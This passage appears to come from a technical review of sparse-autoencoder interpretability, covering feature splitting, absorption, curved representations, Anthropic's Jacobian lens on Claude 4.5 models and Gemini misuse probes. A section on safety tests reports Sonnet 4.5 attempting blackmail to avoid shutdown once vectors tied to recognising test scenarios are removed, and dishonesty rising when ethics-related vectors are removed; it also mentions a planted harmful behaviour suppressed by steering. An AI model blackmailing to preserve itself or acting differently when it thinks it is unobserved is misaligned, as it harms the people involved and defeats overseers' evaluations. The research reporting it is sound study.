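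Splitting could be a sign that an SAE is tiling a curve, but SAE training can also cause it even when every feature has a single direction. There may also be no single correct list of features, in which case a split replaces one valid description with another.

### Absorption among perfectly linear features

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a related failure called feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off in some cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents the general feature there. This happens when features form a hierarchy, where the specific feature never occurs without the general one.

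Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" as two perpendicular unit vectors, f₁ and f₂. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs this with both latents at an activity of 1, for a total of 2. But the second latent's unit dictionary vector could point along f₁ + f₂ instead. That latent alone would then reconstruct the activation perfectly with an activity of √2, the length of f₁ + f₂, which reduces the total activity from 2 to about 1.41.

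The SAE can also reach this arrangement gradually. If the specific latent takes over a share δ of the general feature, the total activity for "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours absorption even though both features are perfect directions. In their own proof, Chanin and colleagues let the merged vector keep its full length, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

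They confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the SAE merged the two as predicted. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was weaker but still present, and the general latent had an activity of 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. TopK-style SAEs have no penalty on activity, but they also absorb features because merging two latents frees a place for another one.

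Dorrell derives a broader rule from the same training objective, that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another does. A latent for labradors therefore can't coexist with one that fires for every dog. The dictionary can replace the "dog" latent with one for each breed, which is splitting, or keep a "dog" latent that fires only for breeds without their own latent, which is absorption.

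Dorrell checked this rule on 3,700 latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. He found no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. An SAE without general latents is therefore poor evidence that the model has no general features.

### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has a known answer for every word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B, then found the latent that best matched each probe in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The latents classified first letters worse than the probes did in every one of these SAEs.

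One latent in layer 3 appeared to represent "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

The researchers then switched off individual latents to see which ones affected the model's answer. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent's vector, switching the latent off no longer made a significant difference. The information about the letter S had therefore moved into the "short" latent, and the model used it there.

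Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, reports average absorption rates of up to about 35% across a range of dictionaries. The rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which another latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues think their method underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

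They also found ordinary splitting in layer 0, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A researcher can repair this kind of split by using the two latents together. Absorption is harder to detect because the general latent looks correct in the examples where it is most active, and nothing about it shows which cases it misses.

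### What nested dictionaries can fix

Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design that Google DeepMind used for Gemma 3, are one response to this problem. Each smaller dictionary inside a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, which penalizes absorption.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for "short". On "short", its squared error is 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it stays off, because the dictionary then reconstructs nothing. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this error. It also reduces total activity by about 0.59, which the training objective multiplies by the sparsity constant λ, so the added error outweighs the reduction unless λ is above about 1.7. The remedy works only if the general latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one.

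Nesting does not have to make reconstruction much worse. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents and about 64 active at a time, a Matryoshka SAE explained 84.7% of the variance, compared with 85.8% for the same design without nesting.

Matryoshka training helps preserve a general feature alongside its special cases. A curve presents a different problem, because each latent that covers a stretch of it is as specific as the others. Every dictionary would still divide the curve into stretches, though the small ones might use fewer and longer stretches than the large ones.

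### Splitting with no natural end

Dorrell shows that hierarchical splitting can continue even after every specific feature has a latent, because the training objective can favour still more latents. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 4. Two separate latents have a total activity of 7, while a single latent pointing in the activation's direction has an activity of only 5. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can therefore have a separate latent for every direction in which an activation lies, even if a few linear features produced all the activations.

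Other results are consistent with this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the data come from two Gaussian distributions, yet a dictionary of 1,000 random latents scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the same problem for transcoders, which are SAE variants that reproduce what a layer computes. Even if the layer computes only a linear map, adding finer latents can keep improving the transcoder's score.

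Splitting can stop if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. As they grew, the number of features found levelled off when the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept rising when it was 0.01. The same network could therefore appear to have a fixed number of features or an ever-growing one, depending on the penalty the researcher chose.

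When the dictionary is too small, the SAE merges correlated features into one latent, a different distortion called hedging. There may be no dictionary size at which every latent corresponds to exactly one of the model's features.

### Latents made of other latents

In Smith's example, an SAE could list three colours and three shapes as six features or as nine combinations, which raises the possibility that neither list is more correct. Researchers have examined this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from Bussmann and colleagues, where a meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

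According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Leask and colleagues (2025) found that many latents can be approximated as a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents". Many of the latents that appear as dictionaries grow are only narrower versions of existing ones. This is a problem when the broader feature is the one the model uses. For example, an SAE could have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if the model's behaviour depended on punctuation in general.

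Individual latents also vary from one SAE to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that latents are unstable between training runs, and Bhalla and colleagues found similar variation across SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs' dictionary vectors matched only weakly, as did their activity on random text. But on activations along a particular curve, such as the one for years, the SAEs matched closely, having divided the curve differently but preserved its shape.

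We would expect unstable latents if SAEs tile curves, because a circle can be cut into arcs starting at any point. But instability alone does not show that a feature is curved. Even when every feature is a direction, training can produce different dictionaries of similar quality, for example if two SAEs absorb the same general feature into different specific latents.

### When one curve takes most of the new latents

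Tiling could also prevent an SAE from finding other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat SAE training as a decision about how to divide N latents among a model's features. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

where L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature when n latents cover it. If every feature has one direction, a single latent is enough for each, and the best strategy is to cover the N most common features. A wider dictionary then always finds rarer ones.

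A manifold can make use of more than one latent, because additional latents cover it more finely. Michaud and colleagues assume that its loss falls in proportion to n^(−β), and that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is greater than α, finer tiling soon stops paying off. The number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width.
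- If β is less than α, the gains from finer tiling shrink more slowly than the gains from adding rarer features. New latents accumulate on common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the last formula is 0.7, so a dictionary with 1,000 times as many latents would find only about 126 times as many features. Even a single manifold can cause this problem. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

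It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows either exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured β by training SAEs on artificial spheres. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β at roughly 0.05. As possible values for α, they considered the exponents that describe how language models' losses fall with size, which range from 0.07 to 0.34, though they call this approach highly speculative. If both estimates were right, SAEs would be missing rare features.

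The paper also estimates α from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope SAEs. When the latents are ranked from most to least active, their firing frequencies fall with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which the paper interprets as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the paper defines the slope as −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. The estimate could be right only if latents match features very poorly, and in that case it would be uninformative.

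Their most reassuring result is that SAEs use far fewer latents when the points on a manifold vary in intensity. When the spheres had a radius of exactly 1, SAEs could use thousands of latents. When the distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of every axis. Circles in real models probably resemble the second case, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius of GPT-2's weekday circle varies with the feature's strength.

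This result may depend on the type of SAE. A ReLU latent fires when an activation extends far enough in one direction. On a circle of fixed radius, this picks out an arc. If the radius varies, an activation 60° from the latent's direction extends as far along it as an activation half as strong at 0°, so the latent can't isolate a short arc. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the latents with the highest values, and scaling an activation barely changes their order. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU SAEs and a variant called JumpReLU, but not TopK. A TopK SAE, such as the one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, might still tile a manifold finely when the strength of activations varies.

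Michaud and colleagues also checked a collection of real SAEs. If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, their vectors should be almost parallel to those of their neighbours. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents fit this pattern. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the SAE the researchers examined more closely, all of these neighbours were dead. Many of the latents still in use fired on single digits or letters, which the researchers suggest may be left over from an attempt to tile a curve. They consider the question of neglect unresolved.

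### Capture, shattering and dilution

Nearly parallel vectors are a sign of very fine tiling, but an SAE can also represent a curve in coarser ways. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve. The same latents are active everywhere on it, at different strengths.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, with little overlap.
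- In dilution, many latents overlap. Several respond to the same stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

Capture is the easiest to interpret, because the latents act as coordinates. Shattering at least gives each latent a clear meaning. In dilution, the latents together preserve the curve's shape, but each one is redundant and hard to interpret.

Bhalla and colleagues first built a benchmark from known shapes. They placed 48 of them, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in a 128-dimensional space and generated each data point as the sum of points from four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they selected the few latents that best explained it and checked how much of the shape those latents could reconstruct.

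The SAE captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, it broke the shapes up across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more it diluted them. All the shapes added together exactly as an SAE assumes, so the wrong sparsity setting can fragment the dictionary even when the representation is additive.

Bhalla and colleagues also examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where quantities such as temperature, age, colour and the year form lines, curves or surfaces. They trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. On average, the SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct one of these shapes than the shape had dimensions. The researchers conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds. The published result is an average over all five designs, so it does not show whether any of them came closer to capturing the manifolds.

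Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A researcher who examined them individually might conclude that the model stores digits and decades as separate features, when together they describe positions on a single helix. The separate description might also be valid, since digits and decades are meaningful parts of a written year.

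### Grouping latents by when they fire

To find a curve in a dictionary, a researcher has to work out which latents belong to the curve. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose vectors point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method can fail, because latents that capture a curve may be perpendicular to each other, and latents that tile it may point in quite different directions.

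They group latents by when they fire instead, using the Ising model, which comes from physics. Each latent i has a value sᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between latents i and j, controlling for all the others. It is positive when the two tend to fire together and negative when they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture produces mostly positive values, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. The method then searches for groups of latents with strong connections of either sign.

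On the artificial benchmark, the groups matched the true shapes well at moderate sparsity settings. In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which represented how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues then compared ways of measuring the similarity between latents. The Ising model and a simpler measure of latents firing together separated three known shapes most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. But the comparison used only three latents for each shape, which is too few to rule out grouping by direction in general.

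The method also can't distinguish a curve from a hierarchy by the signs of the connections alone. Latents for different dog breeds exclude each other just as strongly as latents for different stretches of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check whether a group's activity is low-dimensional. They still describe grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

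### Can curvature explain earlier failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features could explain many of the disappointing results researchers have reported with SAEs. Different training runs may find different latents because there are many ways to divide the same curve among latents. Steering with one latent may be unreliable because it pushes the activation off the curve, as adding a fixed vector does on the weekday circle. Automatic descriptions of latents may be poor because each latent covers only part of the curve.

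This account is plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of each failure comes from curvature. Absorption can cause similar problems without curvature. For example, Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma 2 2B gave for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs changed the answer substantially on average, but the edit worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. It also worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the wider ones. First letters are separate categories, so curvature is an unlikely explanation. The pattern fits absorption, which leaves a letter's latent inactive on some words that begin with that letter and is more common in wide dictionaries.

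### Telling a curve from a hierarchy

A researcher who finds several narrow latents in place of one broad latent can run the following tests:

| Test | Separate directions in a hierarchy | One curve |
|---|---|---|
| Does splitting stop as the dictionary widens? | Either is possible | Either is possible |
| Do the latents cover successive ranges of a continuous quantity? | No | Yes, if the SAE tiles the curve |
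| Does the model treat points between them as intermediate values? | No | Yes |
| How many dimensions do the latents' vectors span? | About as many as there are latents | Possibly far fewer |

Widening the dictionary to see whether features keep splitting is the least useful test for curvature. Splitting can continue without limit even when every feature is a direction, and it can stop when the features lie on a curve, as it did for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of dimensions the split features span is more informative, though superposition can also fit separate features into fewer dimensions than there are features.

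An ordered series of latents is better evidence of curvature. Dorrell found that an ideal dictionary never needs more than two latents, one for each direction, to represent a quantity that varies along a straight line. Several latents covering successive ranges of one quantity therefore suggest that the quantity does not lie on a line. The latents for weekdays and character counts form such a series, but those for capital and lowercase "L" do not, and neither do the three for base64, as far as anyone has reported.

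Checking how the model behaves between the latents is the strongest of these tests, but only if the points between them are meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations in small steps between the average activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. This is only moderately strong evidence, because moving between two unrelated categories could also change the probabilities smoothly. Engels and colleagues' result for "very late on Tuesday" is more convincing because it didn't require editing the activations.

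None of these tests shows whether the split is useful for understanding the model. Showing this would require evidence that the narrow latents affect later layers differently, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study that establishes this for the split it discusses.

Splitting alone is not evidence of nonlinearity, because ordinary SAE training is expected to split perfectly linear features too. Even when further tests point to a curve, the activation can still be additive. Michaud et al. and Bhalla et al. both assume additivity in their models, so their results can't show whether it fails.

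None of these studies measures how splitting changes with model size. Chanin and colleagues tested models with roughly 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, but the models came from three different families and their SAEs were trained differently. Even a comparison within one family would have to control for dictionary width, because researchers usually train wider dictionaries on larger models, and wider dictionaries have more splitting and absorption even when the model stays the same.

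## Linear methods on the largest models

Most of the evidence on how features split or curve comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published similar tests on their own commercial models. The results show that linear tools are useful on models near the frontier. But a test is evidence about linearity only if its result would have been different had the features been curved or not additive.

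### A vector for every token in the vocabulary

The more detailed report is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic. The title refers to a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once the brain broadcasts it through a shared workspace. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

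Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the model's vocabulary its own vector. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how each number in one activation responds to a small change in each number of an earlier one. Hernandez and colleagues averaged such matrices over eight examples of a single relation. The Anthropic researchers averaged them over 1,000 varied texts, measuring how a change at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. If J is this average for one layer, and U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token, then

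lens vector v for a token = that token's row of UJ

The product v · h estimates how strongly an activation h disposes the model to produce that token, now or later.

Averaging favours directions whose effect is the same in most contexts. If a direction pushed towards a word in half of the texts and away from it in the other half, the effects would cancel. The truth direction that reversed during some conversations with Gemma 3 might therefore barely show up in such a lens. The lens can show that some directions are stable, but not that most are.

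The researchers describe part of each activation as a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

with no negative coefficients and usually at most 25 lens vectors. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. It is a union of cones, because lengthening any point in it gives another point in the same cone. Contributions add and intensity scales by definition, so the study assumes the geometry that Olah called linear and then tests how well it predicts the effects of edits.

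It also assumes that a readout vector can be used for steering, which Yao and colleagues questioned. The researchers add a lens vector v, which is a readout like a probe's weights, to an activation h. This raises v · h by v · v, whatever h is. If the linear approximation is even roughly right, the model should then be more likely to say the word that v corresponds to. Edits meant to produce a different word are more informative.

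### Exchanging a spider for an ant

One such edit uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, "spider" ranks highly in the lens, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the spider and ant vectors the activation contained, c_spider and c_ant, and exchanged the two amounts:

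new h = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stayed the same, and the model's top answer became 6.

The spider vector might have contained part of the vector for 8, in which case the edit would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model appears to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs.

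The following table gives the results of this and other edits:

| Edit | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange an unstated intermediate concept, in 50 prompts | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | The intended answer came first in 54%, 70% and 70% of trials |
| Exchange the subject of a question, such as France for China, in 16 kinds of question | Sonnet 4.5 | The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
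| Remove 28 vectors for tokens such as "fake" and "simulation" | Sonnet 4.5 | Responses calling a scenario a test fell from 71% to 3% |
| Remove 176 vectors for tokens about ethics and reflection, after training for honesty | Haiku 4.5 | The dishonesty score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, against 0.25 before training |

The first row is a rare comparison of model sizes within one commercial family. It shows no sign that lens vectors work less well in larger models, although with only 50 prompts, the 16-point advantage over Haiku could be chance. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text. The concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models, but this may be because larger models follow the instruction better.

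These edits support additivity. In the second row, the same exchange changed the answers to questions about a country's capital, language and continent, with the rest of the activation left in place. This is much broader evidence than the edit to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used a single sentence. But even at double strength, the exchange failed in nearly half of the trials.

Exchanges failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't line up with the vectors for number words. A helix like the one in GPT-J would be one such form, but the failed exchanges don't show what shape the number representations have.

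A successful exchange doesn't rule out curvature either. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle, the lens has a vector pointing at each day, and the activation is at Monday. Exchanging the amounts of Monday and Thursday moves the activation exactly to Thursday. This works on a circle because the edit specifies both the start and the destination, whereas adding a fixed vector for "one day later" fails. The same edit would also work if each day had its own perpendicular axis. The 16 kinds of question included some about months, which lie on circles in open models, so even perfect results on those questions would not have shown that months are separate directions.

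### Editing for safety tests

The third row comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's emails. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The unedited model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors related to artificial scenarios, it attempted blackmail in 13. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

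The vectors clearly affected behaviour, but the experiment doesn't identify a single direction for "this is a test". The 28 tokens include the variants "fak", "fake" and "faker", along with "benchmark", "dummy" and "mock". Together they might correspond to one direction, several related features or a small subspace.

In the fourth row, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted it with a question. The model also became more honest when nobody interrupted it. Removing the 176 vectors reversed over 80% of that improvement but did not change the untrained model's score.

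On a second benchmark, the effect was less specific to the trained model. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 vectors raised it to 0.23. Removing the same vectors also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10, so more than half of the 0.18 rise in the trained model might be unrelated to what the training added.

### The part of the activation outside the lens

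The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations beyond what random vectors explained. To test their claim that this small part has a special role, the researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging activations just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of these vectors' variance was in the J-space.

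They then split each concept vector into its J-space component and the remainder, scaled both to the same length, and tried to use each to change which item the model named when asked to think of one. The J-space component put the intended item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The construction explains part of this result. The lens vectors are the directions that most directly affect the model's output, and the remainder is what is left after removing the strongest of them, so it should have little direct effect on the answer. Garg and colleagues also found that the vector that represents a feature can be almost at right angles to the vector that reads it, so a feature stored along a single direction could have most of its variance outside the J-space. In addition, the two components were scaled to equal length. A component with 6–7%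 of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the scaling enlarged its relative effect nearly fourfold.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way, because it used intermediate concepts that were not the answer. Swapping the J-space components of these concepts produced the intended answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainders did so in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the effect therefore passed through the lens vectors.

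Many other abilities depend much less on the lens vectors. When the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. These results are good evidence for useful directions in one kind of processing, but the lens vectors leave over 90% of the variance in the activations undescribed. That variance could consist of other single directions, curves, or contributions that don't combine by addition.

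Removing the lens vectors did much less damage when Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems step by step in text than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Models that reason at length may therefore rely less on these directions for intermediate results. This finding is about where the model keeps information, and it doesn't show whether the remaining internal features are more or less linear.

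The study also estimated how many lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors to the reconstruction until another one improved it no more than a random vector would. In the middle layers, the number was typically about 25. Capacity theory depends on how many features are active together, but this count is only a partial estimate because it excludes all features outside the J-space.

The count may also include one feature several times. After the model read only the word "shark", words such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" ranked highly in the lens. Several lens vectors can apparently represent one broad concept, much as many SAE latents can together represent one curve. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any point across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

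### One count in two forms

Character counting provides the clearest sign that a useful direction can coexist with a different kind of structure. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with regular line breaks and asked it to continue the text, state how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number.

In one example, the model answered "46" to the second task and "F", for "forty-six", to the third. Number tokens appeared in the lens in both cases. When the researchers swapped the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answers became "65" and "S". When the model only had to continue the text, no number tokens appeared, but it still broke the line at about the right place, and the swap had no effect on the break. The pattern held across 11 passages.

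Sonnet 4.5 must therefore represent the line length in a form the lens doesn't detect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count used for line breaks lies on a curve, and Sonnet 4.5 may use something similar. A researcher who tested only the model's answers about the number of characters would find strong, causally effective vectors for numbers. They might conclude that the model represents the count as a set of separate directions, which could be wrong for line breaks even though it would be right for the stated answer.

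A direction can also be present during a task without affecting the model's output. The researchers gave the model eight passages without naming the language, and swapped the vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" was just as common in the lens. Passing a causal test on one task therefore doesn't show that every part of the model uses the same representation.

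### Halfway between two countries

Another experiment tested what happens between two concepts, and its main measurement didn't use the lens. The researchers replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They increased α from 0 to 1 in 40 sentences, using 16 pairs of countries. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries.

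In early layers, the activation moved along this line roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other as α changed. Even an equal mixture usually ended up near one of the two.

The switch is nonlinear, but it is consistent with linear representation, which allows a feature to be a nonlinear function of the input. It shows that these layers represent countries as separate categories and make little use of positions between them. In Mistral, by contrast, the position of "very late on Tuesday" between the days carried meaning. Mixing March and May in Sonnet 4.5 could help distinguish the two cases. If the mixture settled near April, the months would probably form an ordered curve in that model too.

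### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into production to detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the best probes performed about as well as classifiers that use Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a fraction of the cost, and did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Signs of misuse are evidently easy to extract from a frontier model's activations, but not all of these probes are linear.

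The report introduces a probe called MultiMax, which classified long texts more accurately than an MLP probe that averages over all tokens. This comparison is weak evidence about the shape of the features, because the probes also combine tokens differently. If only 10 tokens in a text of 10,000 indicate an attack, they make up 0.1% of the average, and even a linear signal could be lost. A probe that combines tokens better would then beat the MLP even if both handle curvature equally well.

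Results also varied a lot between probes trained from different random starting points, especially nonlinear ones. The researchers used this variation by training many probes and choosing the best, which also did better on separate test data.

Keeping the best of 20 MLP probes trained from different starting points is sensible for a monitoring system, but it complicates the use of MLP probes as a test for nonlinearity. If an MLP probe's AUROC varies between starting points with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 20 would score about 0.02 above their average. That is two thirds of the gap that Agarwal used to classify a feature as nonlinear. Standard linear probes usually reach much the same solution from any starting point, so they gain far less from repeated attempts. A fair comparison would give both kinds of probe the same number of attempts and the same way of combining tokens.

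### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the edits on Claude without its weights. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the work. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, during the study. Some of their questions led to changes in it. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work, and their scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication.

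Outsiders can still use the method on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one open model, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts lens results for other open models. This work can show whether the lens is reliable in general, but it can't confirm the success rates for Claude.

Another reason for caution is that companies and researchers choose which concepts to test and have more reason to publish a direction that works than one that fails. The Anthropic researchers are more open about this than most. They report many failed exchanges and some results they couldn't interpret, and their lens covers the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of chosen concepts. But the vocabulary also limits which concepts the lens can show clearly. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears only as two separate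 tokens, and a concept with no simple name may not appear clearly at all.

The lens also gave mostly meaningless results in the first third of the network. The researchers can't tell whether these layers hold no content that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a geometry that the lens can't read. The lens can't show how concepts relate to each other, either. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate which belongs to which. If the model binds concepts by multiplication, as Zhang and McCoy found in small networks, the list would omit the relationship even if every word in it were correct.

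### Small "analog" models as stand-ins

To give researchers something to study when they can't access a closed model, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that governments should require every company that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, then train it to imitate the larger model's outputs (distillation). They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

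For this to work, findings about the analog must also apply to the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues base their case partly on two sets of experiments with steering vectors. In the first, Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that suppressed a planted harmful behaviour in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They used a small network to translate it for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The translated vectors reduced the rate of the behaviour in both models from nearly 100% to below 5%, about as low as vectors found in the larger models themselves.

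Lee, Weber and colleagues found that the distances between token embeddings were similar in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map between the embeddings of two models and used it to translate steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. At each steering strength, the translated vectors had nearly the same effect as the larger model's own vectors.

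These results are encouraging evidence that some directions have counterparts in larger models, but they don't reach the proposed scale. The largest model steered with vectors from smaller models had 8 billion parameters, at most eight times as many as the models that supplied the vectors. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The comparison that extends to 70 billion parameters is of token embeddings, but most of the features at issue are in the middle layers.

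Upadhyay and colleagues also assume much of what they would need to show. They expect a steering vector from a 1-billion-parameter model to work in a 700-billion-parameter one because, they say, feature directions remain stable across scale. They cite Elhage and colleagues' toy networks as support, but those networks were far too small to show what happens between two language models. If translating between models requires a trained network, success shows that the two models have corresponding features, but not that the feature directions are stable.

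Other findings suggest that results from a smaller model may not hold in a larger one. Marks and Tegmark found a shared truth direction for number comparisons only in their largest model, so a vector found in a smaller one could represent something else. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that were barely detectable in the 4-billion-parameter version. The smaller version is about 15% of the size, well above the proposed limit for an analog. Researchers who studied only that version might have concluded that the direction was safe to use.

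Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that reliable transfer is a "critical assumption" and that frontier models may have behaviours their analogs lack. They call for continued testing. This would need the companies' help, because fitting the translation requires data from inside the larger model. Analogs could be valuable for such testing even if they turn out to be poor substitutes. Outsiders could publish a test on the analog, and the company could run the same test on the frontier model. Because the two models would share training data, any difference would be easier to attribute to size than in most existing comparisons, although distillation could also affect the result.

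## What each outcome would mean for sparse-feature interpretability

Whether researchers test a frontier model directly or through a smaller analog, what they should do next depends on which of the four outcomes they find. Each outcome has different consequences for SAEs, for circuits (accounts of how latents in one layer affect later layers), for probes and steering, and for any claim that a model lacks a feature:

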